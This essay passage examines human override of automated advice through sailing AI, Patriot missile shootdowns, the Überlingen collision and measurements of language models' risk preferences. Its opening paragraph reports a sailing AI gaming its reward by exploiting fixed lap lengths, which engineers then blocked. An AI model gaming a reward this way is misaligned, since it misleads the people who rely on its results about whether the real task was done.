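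According to Sailing World's *How A Bot Made Team New Zealand Faster and Smarter*, the AI learned by trial and error to operate 14 controls, including the steering, sails and foils. It received a reward at each moment for progress towards the next mark. Early on, it learned that every practice lap lasted the same length of time, so it turned straight into the wind for the last few seconds to gain extra progress. This would work badly in a race, where the boat has to keep sailing. The engineers had to vary the length of the laps to stop it. They also limited how fast the AI could move the controls, because a foil that only a superhuman crew could manage would have been useless.

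McKinsey says the AI eventually beat the sailors in the simulator and that they learned manoeuvres from it. The AI could therefore have influenced how the crew sailed without being on the boat. A helmsman who has practised a turn learned from the software can use it in a race without having a recommendation to accept or reject. Sailing World adds that the team had been experimenting with AI for tactics, but describes this as a future development.

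The rules for 2024 are stronger evidence that crews had no onboard tactical adviser. RNZ (2021) reported almost three years before the event that organisers would supply starting software to all the teams. Yachts and Yachting's *New AC75 Class Rule and Technical Regulations released after consultation process* (2022) announced the detailed rules for the boats. Version 2.0 of that *AC75 Class Rule* provides for a standard tactical application and prohibits giving the crew "any other pre-start or tactical race information". It also forbids teams from using their own systems to estimate the boat's position on the course. An AI that recommended when to tack would have broken the ban on other tactical information, unless a later amendment relaxed it.

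The *AC75 Class Rule* also prevented an AI from steering or flying the boat. It requires the eight crew members, who "shall all be human beings", to control the moving surfaces, and it restricts the signals that the control systems may use, so a computer could not measure the boat's height above the water and adjust the foils by itself.

The rules left more room for advice on sail trim, which Paté-Cornell also mentions. They let a team's screens show readings from the boat's own sensors, some delayed by about two seconds, and did not clearly rule out software that suggested a better setting. It is not public whether Team New Zealand used such software, and Paté-Cornell notes that teams keep the capabilities of their best systems secret. Her example still describes a choice that a skipper could face, as Alinghi's navigator did in 2007, but the 2024 victory is poor evidence that following an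 AI's tactical advice wins races.

### One standard display for 2027

For the next America's Cup, in Naples in 2027, America's Cup's *AC75 Class Rule* (2025) gives every team the same tactical display, called TRACI. Under Rule 36 of version 3.01, dated 9 September 2025, TRACI shows the wind speed and direction and a map with the boat's position, the course boundaries and, if their positions are available, the other boats. It also shows the time to the boundary, the time remaining on each tack, and the laylines, the lines along which a boat can reach the mark without tacking again.

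Before a race, teams may enter their boat's speed table and figures for its acceleration and manoeuvres, so that the predictions fit their boat. They may not change these settings during a race, and they may never modify the system itself. Teams also may not use their own computers to estimate any boat's position or anything about timing, even from numbers a sailor types in. They receive the boat's latitude and longitude for their records, but only after a delay of about 30 seconds, in which a boat sailing at 100 kilometres an hour travels more than 800 metres.

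In the terms used for medical advice, TRACI provides information and predictions but no recommendation. It does not recommend how much risk to take, so the skipper has no such recommendation to override. The predictions can still be wrong. If a foil is damaged in the second leg, the boat will no longer match its speed table, and the crew cannot correct the settings until after the race. They have to recognise that the times on the screen are too optimistic and adjust for this in their heads.

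Paté-Cornell asks at what point technology will dominate the sport at the expense of the crew's skill. For tactics, the organisers give everyone the same tool and leave the judgment to the sailors. Under the rule, the class should be "demanding to sail". A hospital would have no reason to make medicine more demanding by withholding a better recommendation from its physicians, so the sport's solution does not carry over to settings where only the result matters.

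### Seven crews and one storm

In an ocean race, a bad decision can injure someone or sink the boat a thousand miles from help. In December 2017, seven crews in the Volvo Ocean Race, a fully crewed round-the-world race, were sailing from Cape Town to Melbourne through the Southern Ocean when forecasts showed a severe storm approaching. Their decisions are unusually easy to compare because they had identical boats and access to the same weather data, and the rules barred them from taking routing advice from ashore.

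They still made different choices. Some sailed hard in the south, where the route was shorter and the wind stronger. Others stayed farther north or slowed down to protect the boat and crew. Routing software would have given all seven very similar advice if it had used the same forecast and table of boat speeds for each.

A hypothetical example shows how they could all have been right. Suppose the southern route saves 12 hours if nothing breaks, but serious damage would add 96 hours. The south is faster on average as long as the chance of damage is below 12.5 percent. An experienced crew that estimates its own chance at 8 percent gains an average of 4.3 hours by going south. A newer crew with a 20 percent chance loses an average of 7.2 hours and should go north. The crews should choose differently because their chances of damage differ, and each crew knows more about its own skill, tiredness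 and worn equipment than a table of boat speeds can include.

The crews' positions could also justify different choices. The race awarded points for finishing order, so a crew in last place, far behind the others, would lose no points by finishing four days later. It might therefore go south despite a 20 percent chance of damage. A crew with a comfortable lead over its closest rival could slow down for a day and keep the same points. Both would depart from the route that is fastest on average for the same reason boat B did in the simulation.

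However, hours and points do not measure danger to people. A skipper might reasonably refuse a route that improved the crew's expected score if it also raised the chance of losing someone overboard. Crews can differ in how much danger they accept for a better result, and the software cannot determine how much they should accept.

The results of the leg do not show who judged best. Team AkzoNobel damaged its mast track and mainsail in a failed gybe (a turn with the wind behind the boat) and finished last, while MAPFRE sailed hard and won. If each of the seven boats had a 10 percent chance of serious damage, the chance of at least one being seriously damaged would be 52 percent. One broken boat is therefore about what we should expect even if every crew had estimated its risk correctly.

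### Alone in the Vendée Globe

The Vendée Globe is a solo, non-stop, unassisted race around the world. In the edition that began in November 2024, skippers downloaded weather forecasts and ran routing software on board, because the rules did not allow a meteorologist ashore to choose their course. An autopilot did most of the steering, since the race takes more than two months and skippers have to sleep.

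A skipper can make a routing program's advice more cautious by reducing the boat speeds in the table, to allow for fatigue or a damaged sail, or by excluding areas where the forecast wind or waves exceed a chosen limit. Comparing routes from several forecasts shows whether the recommended course depends on one forecast being right. But a limit is a crude way to express an attitude to risk. If a skipper excludes winds above 40 knots, the program rejects any route with 41 knots of wind, however much time it would save, and ignores the danger of sailing in 39 knots.

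In December 2024, the leaders faced a deep storm in the southern Indian Ocean. Charlie Dalin and Sébastien Simon stayed in the south and tried to keep ahead of the worst of it, while Yoann Richomme and others went north to avoid it. Dalin and Simon gained a large lead. Dalin won the race in January 2025, but Richomme recovered to finish second, about a day later, and Simon was third. A detour of several hundred miles to protect the boat was much easier to justify with weeks of sailing left than it would have been a day from the finish, because the skipper still had time to win back some of the distance.

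The skippers also relied on safety functions that could act or raise an alarm while they slept. Some autopilots could change course if the boat heeled too far, and some boats carried cameras whose software looked for floating objects. Such a function may depart from the course the skipper has set, temporarily overriding the skipper's decision. The skipper is on the loop only when awake, and an alarm has to be loud enough to wake an exhausted person. Too many false alarms deprive the skipper of sleep, which will make the skipper's next decisions worse.

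These functions can fail without warning. In the previous edition, Boris Herrmann was asleep when his boat hit a fishing vessel less than 100 miles from the finish, and he said that none of his alarms had sounded. Being able to override the system did not protect him, because he was the only person who could have done so and he did not know anything was wrong.

### The authority of the skipper and the ship's master

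The rules of ocean racing leave the final decision to the boat, whatever the software recommends. Under the racing rules of World Sailing, the sport's governing body, a boat alone is responsible for deciding whether to start or continue a race. World Sailing's safety regulations for offshore racing make the safety of the boat and crew the "sole and inescapable responsibility" of the person in charge, whom the entrant must name. An inspection by the organisers does not reduce that responsibility, and a skipper could hardly argue that a routing program had taken it over.

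A similar rule for commercial ships also protects the master, or captain, from interference by their employer, which may want a faster passage or a lower fuel bill. Under Regulation 34-1 in Chapter V of SOLAS, the main international treaty on safety at sea, no one, including the owner, charterer and operating company, may prevent or restrict a decision that is necessary, in the master's professional judgment, for safety of life at sea or protection of the marine environment. If a routing service recommends a course through a storm and the master judges it unsafe, the company may not order the master to follow it.

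Unlike the nurse with the sepsis alert, a master does not need anyone's permission to avoid a storm. A company can still put pressure on its masters, for example by rating them on fuel consumption, much as naviHealth did with its length-of-stay target.

SOLAS Chapter V also requires that the crew be able to take manual control immediately when a ship uses automatic steering in heavy traffic, poor visibility or another hazardous situation. In these situations, the officer in charge must have a qualified helmsman available without delay.

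The master's protected discretion covers only safety and the environment. A captain who leaves the recommended route on a hunch that another will save two hours is making a commercial decision, and the company may overrule it.

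## Two accidents: Patriot missiles in 2003 and the Überlingen collision in 2002

A ship's master usually has hours to decide whether to leave a recommended route, but the crews in two well-documented accidents with automated systems had about a minute or less. In Iraq in 2003, US soldiers failed to stop their Patriot air-defence system from shooting down two friendly aircraft. Both failures were missed overrides. Near the German town of Überlingen in 2002, an airline crew made a false override by acting against a correct instruction from a collision-avoidance system, and 71 people died in the collision.

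Neither system was AI in the modern sense, because neither learned from data. Engineers wrote the rules that Patriot used to classify objects and that the aircraft system used to choose between "climb" and "descend". The accidents are still relevant to AI advice because the people involved faced the same task of quickly accepting or rejecting a machine's output with little means of checking it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses Patriot as a case study. Learned AI may make the task harder, since investigators could at least read Patriot's rules afterwards and find the ones that had gone wrong.

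### A British Tornado returning to base

Patriot's radar tracks airborne objects, and its computer classifies them by flight path and other characteristics. The operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless someone stops it.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming directly at the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic IFF ("identification friend or foe") challenge, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They got no answer and fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

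The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. The Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many missile types from around the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower, to fit the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

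The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the ministry. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied Patriot crews for decades, puts the time at less than 10 seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The two figures may measure different parts of the process. If the crew did have a minute, waiting could have saved the Tornado, because the inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

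The crew had the authority to hold their fire, but their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had concentrated on generic threats rather than on Iraq's weapons or false alarms. The crew also had permission to shoot in self-defence, and US Central Command concluded that they had followed the existing rules, as *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports.

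US batteries fired at nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft during the campaign. The Tornado was the only target they engaged as an anti-radiation missile. Commanders could not have known that in advance, but if they had told the crew that an anti-radiation missile attack was unlikely, the missing IFF reply would have been weaker evidence of an enemy.

### A US Navy jet and a false missile track

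After the Tornado was shot down, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This was supposed to give people a second look at each target.

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot missile shot down a Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) begins its account with radar interference that produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare for a shot. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the false target and found White's aircraft.

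The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's version, in which two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and the centre then ordered the launch of two interceptors. In this version, people chose to fire because several stations agreed, whereas in Hawley's account the director did not realise there was a shot to stop.

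That agreement made the operators "increasingly confident", but its value as evidence depended on whether a single cause could produce the same error at every station. Suppose each of three stations has a 1 in 100 chance of showing a false missile. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a million. If the same interference causes the error at all three, the chance is still about 1 in 100, so agreement from the other two stations may add little information.

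Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight and that the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command later said no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Why it is hard to monitor a system that is usually right

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, compared Patriot's nine engagements of enemy missiles with some 41,000 coalition sorties over 30 days. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,500 sorties. Because there were so few enemy missiles, these two mistakes made up 18 percent of all engagements. Someone who had watched friendly aircraft pass safely for weeks would still have concluded that the system was almost never wrong.

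An operator's daily experience also discourages checking. The general who asked Hawley to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". If an operator sees 50 classifications in a shift and one in 1,000 is wrong, about 95 percent of shifts will pass without an error. Careful checking will therefore nearly always seem like a waste of time.

Hawley gives several reasons why that minute goes badly. People cannot stay fully alert for long when nothing unusual happens. When the computer does most of the work, they also lose track of what it is doing, so they are slower to notice a fault and need time to understand the situation before they can act. Their skills deteriorate too. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years training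 mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied.

Automation can therefore increase the training an operator needs, even as it reduces the work. After the 1991 Gulf War, however, the Army gave crews less training and put less experienced people in key positions. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but operator training did not cover this. The Army's own board criticised the emphasis on "rote drills". Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the crew can legally and physically stop it.

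A systems engineer told Hawley that the firing logic in Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to intercept warheads at the edge of space in a nuclear war, where letting one through was far worse than shooting at the wrong object. Patriot used the same approach in skies full of friendly aircraft. Others had already decided for the crews which error was worse, as they do for a patient with the weighted X-ray model, and the crews were trained not to question that judgment.

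Hawley does not oppose automation, because operators who checked every missile in a mass attack could be overwhelmed. During the Iraq campaign, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas and none did any damage, a result that slower crews might not have achieved.

### What changed after the shootdowns

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, first responded to the second shootdown by prohibiting batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley judged that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because there is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile lands. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested in that campaign.

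The Army later added satellite radio links between battalions and higher headquarters, and software that classified aircraft better, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). It also added incidents like those in Iraq to its training and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. The officer who reviewed the RAF inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a check of each aircraft's IFF after take-off.

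The improvements were incomplete. When the Army tested new software and a larger command team in 2006, mistaken engagements like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent", in Hawley's words. In 2017, Hawley wrote that training was still too short for such a complex job and that soldiers moved on before they became really proficient.

The problem extends beyond Patriot. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet after its crew mistook it for an anti-ship missile. A voice came over the radio saying "Stop shooting at us," according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

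### The last fifty seconds at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. Both were at 36,000 feet, on courses that would cross near Lake Constance. Zurich air traffic control was responsible for both, but only one of the two controllers on duty was working. Managers had for years tolerated letting the other rest when night traffic was light. The working controller did not notice the conflict in time.

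Both aircraft had the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft to work out whether a collision is likely. It first warns the crew about the traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend, which the pilots carry out themselves. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend".

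*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the sequence of events from the flight recorders, radar data and the Tupolev's TCAS memory. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Seconds before collision | Distance | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.9 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | 8.5 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly | Level flight |
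| 36 | 7.1 | Pilot begins to descend; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend" |
| 34 | 6.7 | Starting down | Autopilot off, starting down |
| 33 | 6.5 | Copilot points out that TCAS says "climb"; instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down | Starting down |
| 30 | 5.9 | Pilot pulls back, and the descent stops steepening | Descending |
| 29 | 5.7 | Controller repeats the order; instructor acknowledges it | Descending |
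| 27 | 5.3 | Pilot pushes forward again | Descending |
| 22 | 4.3 | Descending | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | 2.5 | Descending | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" to Zurich |
| 8 | 1.5 | TCAS: "increase climb"; copilot repeats that it says "climb" | Descending |
| 0 | 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The controller's instruction to descend came seven seconds before the TCAS advisory to climb. The Tupolev crew had just begun to obey the controller, so following TCAS would have meant reversing a manoeuvre already under way. The pilot pulled back on the controls, perhaps in delayed response to "climb", although the BFU thinks it was to adjust the rate of descent. The controller's second order then ended the crew's discussion.

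The copilot, who was sitting behind the pilots and had no official function on the flight, seems to have understood the advisory's importance but had no authority to act on it. The instructor, a more senior pilot who was in command, had chosen to follow the controller.

The Tupolev crew had seen the Boeing's lights, but on a dark night they could not reliably judge its height or direction. The controller then told them the traffic was ahead to the right, at two o'clock, when it was to the left, at ten o'clock, and the instructor apparently searched the wrong part of the sky. The controller had no way of knowing what advisories either crew had received from TCAS. The Tupolev crew never reported their advisory, and the Boeing crew could not report theirs for 23 seconds, partly because the radio channel was busy.

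### Why coordinated advice depends on both crews

The instruction to descend could have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. To see why it failed, suppose both aircraft start at the same height, and each crew that manoeuvres responds five seconds after the advisory by climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute, the normal rate for a TCAS advisory. Each aircraft that manoeuvres then moves about 775 feet in the remaining 31 seconds.

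| Tupolev | Vertical gap if the Boeing descends | Vertical gap if the Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs | 1,550 feet | 775 feet |
| Stays level | 775 feet | 0 |
| Descends | 0 | 775 feet |

Aircraft take several seconds to reach that rate, so the actual gaps would have been somewhat smaller, but the pattern would have been the same. If the Tupolev crew had ignored both instructions and flown level, the Boeing's descent would probably have taken it safely underneath. Instead they descended too, which cancelled the effect of the Boeing crew's correct response.

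In a coordinated system, each person's safe choice depends on what the other person does, whereas a patient who declines a biopsy does not make another patient's biopsy more dangerous. The Boeing pilots had followed their advisory correctly and could not tell that the other crew was following someone else's instructions. When TCAS issued an advisory to descend faster, they complied but still could not get below the other aircraft, which was also descending.

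Pilots would be safer if everyone always followed the controller than if some followed the controller and others TCAS. But there are good reasons to prefer TCAS in the last minute before a possible collision, because it updates its measurements about every second and advises both crews at the same time, whereas a controller has to speak to them one at a time. An advisory also usually means that the controller's normal separation has failed or is about to, which is when a late instruction from the controller is least likely to deserve priority.

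TCAS can adapt to some extent if one crew does not follow its instructions. Newer software, which Europe required on existing airliners from December 2015, is better at reversing the instructions when the aircraft are both climbing or both descending. This makes an override less dangerous, but a reversal leaves both crews with less time to respond.

### How the rules changed

Before the accident, the guidance was inconsistent. German rules told pilots to follow an advisory unless they could see the other aircraft and decided that no change was necessary. Even then, the rules prohibited manoeuvring opposite to the advisory. The Tupolev's operating manual also prohibited this, but it described air traffic control as "the main and major condition of collision avoidance", and a table in it labelled the response to "climb, climb" as a recommendation to the crew. The BFU counted this confusion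 among the causes of the accident and found that international and national rules were incomplete and partly contradictory.

Training had not resolved this either. The Boeing pilots had practised responding to advisories in a simulator. The Tupolev crew had studied TCAS and passed a test, but their airline had no suitable simulator, and neither pilot at the controls had received a real advisory before.

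The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, clarified its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They may depart from the advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

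FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports a similar position from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, which gave advisories priority over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. Warnings of a stall, in which the wings lose lift, also take priority over advisories. A crew may therefore refuse to climb faster if the aircraft is already climbing as steeply as it safely can, but not simply because they think the controller understands the situation better.

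Pilots also have to act when TCAS gives no advice. It cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off, so a pilot who sees one ahead must avoid it without help.

### Having the power to override and using it sparingly

Taken separately, the two accidents seem to support opposite rules. The Tornado shootdown might suggest that operators should question the machine more, and the Überlingen collision that they should obey it. The circumstances of each accident explain much of the difference.

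| | Patriot crew and the Tornado | Tupolev crew |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Under 10 seconds or about a minute, depending on the source | 36 seconds from advisory to collision |
| Information | A symbol, no IFF reply and poor links to headquarters | A TCAS display, lights in the dark and a controller who misplaced the traffic |
| Reliability | 2 of 11 engagements in the campaign were mistakes | The advice to both crews was correct |
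| Coordination | Holding fire did not upset another crew's manoeuvre | Descending cancelled the Boeing's manoeuvre |
| Better choice | Wait | Climb |

Both crews may have had less than a minute, so time alone does not explain the difference. A pause would probably have helped the Patriot crew because new evidence was about to appear. Waiting over Lake Constance would have used up the time the aircraft had to separate.

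Paté-Cornell's claim that the responsible person must be able to override is consistent with the aviation rule. TCAS leaves the pilots at the controls, and the rule limits the reasons for which they should reject its advice. An invented example shows how much those limits could reduce errors. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 advisories are wrong. Crews with complete discretion catch 8 of the wrong ones but reject 2 percent of the good ones, for a total of about 202 errors. Crews who override only for specified dangers catch 6 of the wrong ones and reject 5 good ones, for a total of 9 errors, though they have the same power to override.

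The same restriction would have worked badly for Patriot crews in Iraq, where nearly a fifth of the shots were mistakes. The Army had in effect told its crews to override sparingly, but had not taught them which warnings to doubt. Pilots have a short list of exceptions and can practise both following an advisory and recognising when they must not. Patriot crews could have had a similar rule, such as holding fire on a supposed anti-radiation missile for as long as was safe when friendly aircraft were returning to a nearby base.

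How readily people should override a system can also depend on the situation, even when their power to override it stays the same. Hawley argues that trust in an automated system should depend on experience in particular conditions. During a mass missile attack with no friendly aircraft nearby, a commander might tell crews to let Patriot fire unless they see a definite fault. On a night with hundreds of friendly flights and few enemy missiles, the commander might require a second source of evidence before firing, one that does not share the first one's weaknesses.

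## Whether setting the AI's risk attitude in advance can replace the override

The Patriot and Tupolev crews had very little time to override their systems. Paté-Cornell prefers an earlier remedy, which is to adjust the AI's risk attitude to fit the person who will act on its advice. This would require developers to disclose the attitude built into the system. She adds that the adjustment may have to wait until the moment of decision, because preferences change, as a skipper's do with the gap to a rival.

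If setting the AI's risk attitude in advance worked perfectly, people would have much less reason to override. Take the person in the earlier formula for V, who catches 60 percent of wrong recommendations and rejects 5 percent of good ones. Suppose 10 percent of the AI's advice is wrong for this person, 6 percentage points because of a mismatched risk attitude and 4 because of factual errors. Overriding then gains an average of 3.7 units per recommendation. Correcting the mismatch gains an average of 6 units, because 6 recommendations in every 100 no longer cause a loss of 100 units each. After the correction, the same person's overrides gain nothing (V is −0.02).

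Matching the AI's risk attitude closely to the person's could therefore be worth more than the override. But someone first has to measure both attitudes and decide whether the person's is the right one to use.

### Measuring a language model's risk attitude

Researchers have to infer a language model's risk attitude from its choices. In *Measuring risk preferences in large language models using adaptive binary search*, Cohen, Littor and colleagues (2026) cast eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as the incident commander in an invented earthquake, wildfire or chemical spill. Each model had to choose between a 60 percent chance of saving 40 people and a 40 percent chance of saving N people. When N is 60, both options save 24 people on average, so a risk-neutral commander should choose the second option once N exceeds 60. The value of N at which a model actually switches to the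 second option is its tipping point.

The researchers found the tipping point by binary search, which keeps halving the range where the answer can lie. They began at N = 60 and asked the model the question 50 times, since its answers can vary. Each time, the model divided seven points between the options, and an average above 3.5 for the riskier one counted as a preference for it. They doubled N if the model preferred the safer option and halved N if it preferred the riskier one, until they had a value on each side of the switch. They then kept testing the midpoint until the two values were no more than five apart. For example, a model might prefer the safer option at 60, the riskier one at 120, 90 and 75, and the safer one again at 68 and 72. The switch then lies between 72 and 75, and the recorded tipping point is 74.

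The researchers also ran a second version of each question that stated the expected value of both options.

| Model | Median tipping point, expected values not stated | Median tipping point, expected values stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74 | 66 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80 | 62 |
| The other six | 58 to 62 | 58 to 62 |

The search cannot distinguish a result of 58 or 62 from exact risk neutrality, so six of the models were close to risk neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the safer option until the riskier one would save about 5.6 more people on average.

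The second column is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to adjust a system in advance. The model could have worked out everything in the added sentence from the numbers already in the question. Yet with N = 70, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would tend to favour the 40 people under the first wording and the 70 people under the second. If its caution came entirely from an exponential utility function for lives saved, its risk tolerance would be about 70 lives under one wording and about 127 under the other. An analyst who wanted to match the model's risk tolerance to a human commander's would not know which figure to correct, and a user who rephrased the question might undo the correction.

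The 95 percent interval for Claude Sonnet 4.6's shift runs from 4 to 8, but Claude Haiku 4.5's runs from 0 to 18, so its apparent shift may be noise. Both models usually split the points four to three, the narrowest possible margin, so their leanings were mild, although Claude Sonnet 4.6's was quite consistent.

A model can also have a neutral tipping point and still answer erratically. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had a median tipping point of 58 under both wordings. But when the question did not state the expected values, it favoured the option with the lower expected value in 22 percent of its answers at values of N other than 60, and its repeated answers to the same question often favoured different options. Changing its average attitude would do little to help a user who asks only once.

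Cohen and colleagues used one pair of probabilities and one kind of outcome, so their figures may not carry over to money or surgery. They collected the answers between February and April 2026, and developers have since released newer models. The method is short enough to repeat, since most searches took 250 to 400 questions. A hospital or fire service would have to repeat it for each new model and for its own kind of decision, preferably under time pressure, because deadlines changed how the models escalated in war games.

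### Measuring the person

Economists often measure a person's risk attitude with hypothetical gambles. In a price list, the riskier option improves from one row to the next, and the row where someone switches to it indicates their attitude, much as the tipping point does for a model. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe how a travel assistant might use this method. An itinerary with a long layover has a 40 percent chance of taking 14 hours and a 60 percent chance of taking 16. One with a short layover has a 40 percent chance of taking 8 hours and a 60 percent chance of taking 20. Both average 15.2 hours, so a traveller who prefers the long layover is averse to risk, at least about travel time.

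They advise against relying on such questions because imaginary choices predict real ones poorly. In an experiment they cite by Holt and Laury (2002), people were more cautious when they would actually receive the winnings, and higher stakes made them more cautious only when the money was real. Different methods also give different answers about which of two people is more risk averse. The earlier question for estimating R, about winning x or losing half of x, is itself a hypothetical gamble, so its answer is only a rough guide.

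Two simpler measures do better. One is a record of the person's past choices, such as trades in an investment account, although it may omit the options the person turned down. The other is the person's own rating, from 0 to 10, of how willing they are to take risks. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans by Dohmen and colleagues, this rating gave a fairly reliable estimate of a person's general willingness. A single underlying trait explained about 60 percent of the variation in people's attitudes across areas such as health, driving and money, so someone could still be bold with savings and timid about surgery.

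Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest sorting users into a few broad classes. An assistant that plans international flights would have the most cautious users arrive at the airport six hours early, the middle group three hours early and the boldest one hour early. The evidence probably doesn't support much finer adjustment than this, but such broad classes would not have helped much in the biopsy example, because risk attitude mattered there only in borderline cases, and an answer of "6 out of 10" is too imprecise to settle those.

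Even a perfect measurement of a user's risk attitude would not show that the AI should copy it, since that depends on whether the AI is the user's proxy or a tool. Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven arrangements, ranging from an AI that fully copies the user's attitude to one with a single attitude set by the developer. Others include an AI that copies the user only within reasonable bounds, one whose default attitude moves part of the way towards the user's, and a menu of systems with fixed attitudes.

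Retirement funds already work like the menu. Customers choose for themselves, but experts have left out extremes such as holding only shares. In figures that Clatterbuck and colleagues take from the broker Charles Schwab, $10,000 invested in 1970 would have grown by 2014 to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one. The aggressive portfolio's worst loss was 44 percent, compared with 14 percent for the conservative one. An AI that copied a nervous customer's attitude to every investment might leave that customer with less than half as much money at retirement, which the customer might regret far more than a few bad years.

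### A risk knob in a self-driving car

Paté-Cornell imagines a knob on the dashboard of a self-driving car that lets the passenger set the car's risk aversion. She sees a problem with liability if the car crashes while the knob is set to high risk tolerance. The manufacturer could blame the passenger for the setting, and the passenger could reply that the manufacturer had offered it and that the car had chosen the manoeuvre.

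Clatterbuck and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Nyholm, tie responsibility to supervision. They contrast two crashes from 2016. In one, a Tesla in autonomous mode hit a truck, and it could make sense to hold the driver accountable if the driver had been told to watch the road and take over. In the other, a Google car hit a bus, and Google accepted some responsibility. Clatterbuck and colleagues assume that the Google car's passenger had no way to supervise it. A passenger who can set the car's risk attitude with a knob falls somewhere in between, because the passenger controls the general level of risk but not a particular turn or stop.

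The knob also sets the risk for pedestrians and other drivers, who have no say in it. A patient who declines a biopsy mainly endangers herself, so the case for letting her choose is much stronger. A developer could limit the knob to a range acceptable to everyone on the road, as the law already limits speed. Passengers might welcome this. Gogoll and Müller, writing about ethical settings for cars, point out that each owner may choose a selfish setting although all of them would prefer everyone to choose a considerate one.

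Despite these problems, a setting has one clear advantage over an override in traffic because it does not require fast reactions. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that when Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the safety driver received an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, which is too little time for anyone to weigh a risk. When a car must decide in a fraction of a second, a passenger's attitude to risk can affect the decision only if it has been set in advance.

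### One rescue or a hundred

The philosopher Johanna Thoma questions whether the user's attitude is the right one to build in. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, she describes an automated rescue centre that can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 percent chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. The second choice saves 1.5 people on average, but many human coordinators would choose the first, and Thoma finds nothing irrational or immoral in that.

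Now suppose a designer has to program the centre for 100 such emergencies. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average. Thoma puts the chance that gambling saves fewer than 100 at under 0.5 percent. It is about 0.04 percent, since the gamble would have to fail at least 67 times in 100. Caution that seemed reasonable in a single case now almost certainly means more deaths, about 50 on average.

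Thoma's second example is a self-driving car approaching a person stumbling at the roadside. Staying in lane has a 0.3 percent chance of killing that person. Changing lanes has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a crash that kills two people in another car. A driver might stay in lane to rule out killing two people. But over 100,000 such incidents, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200.

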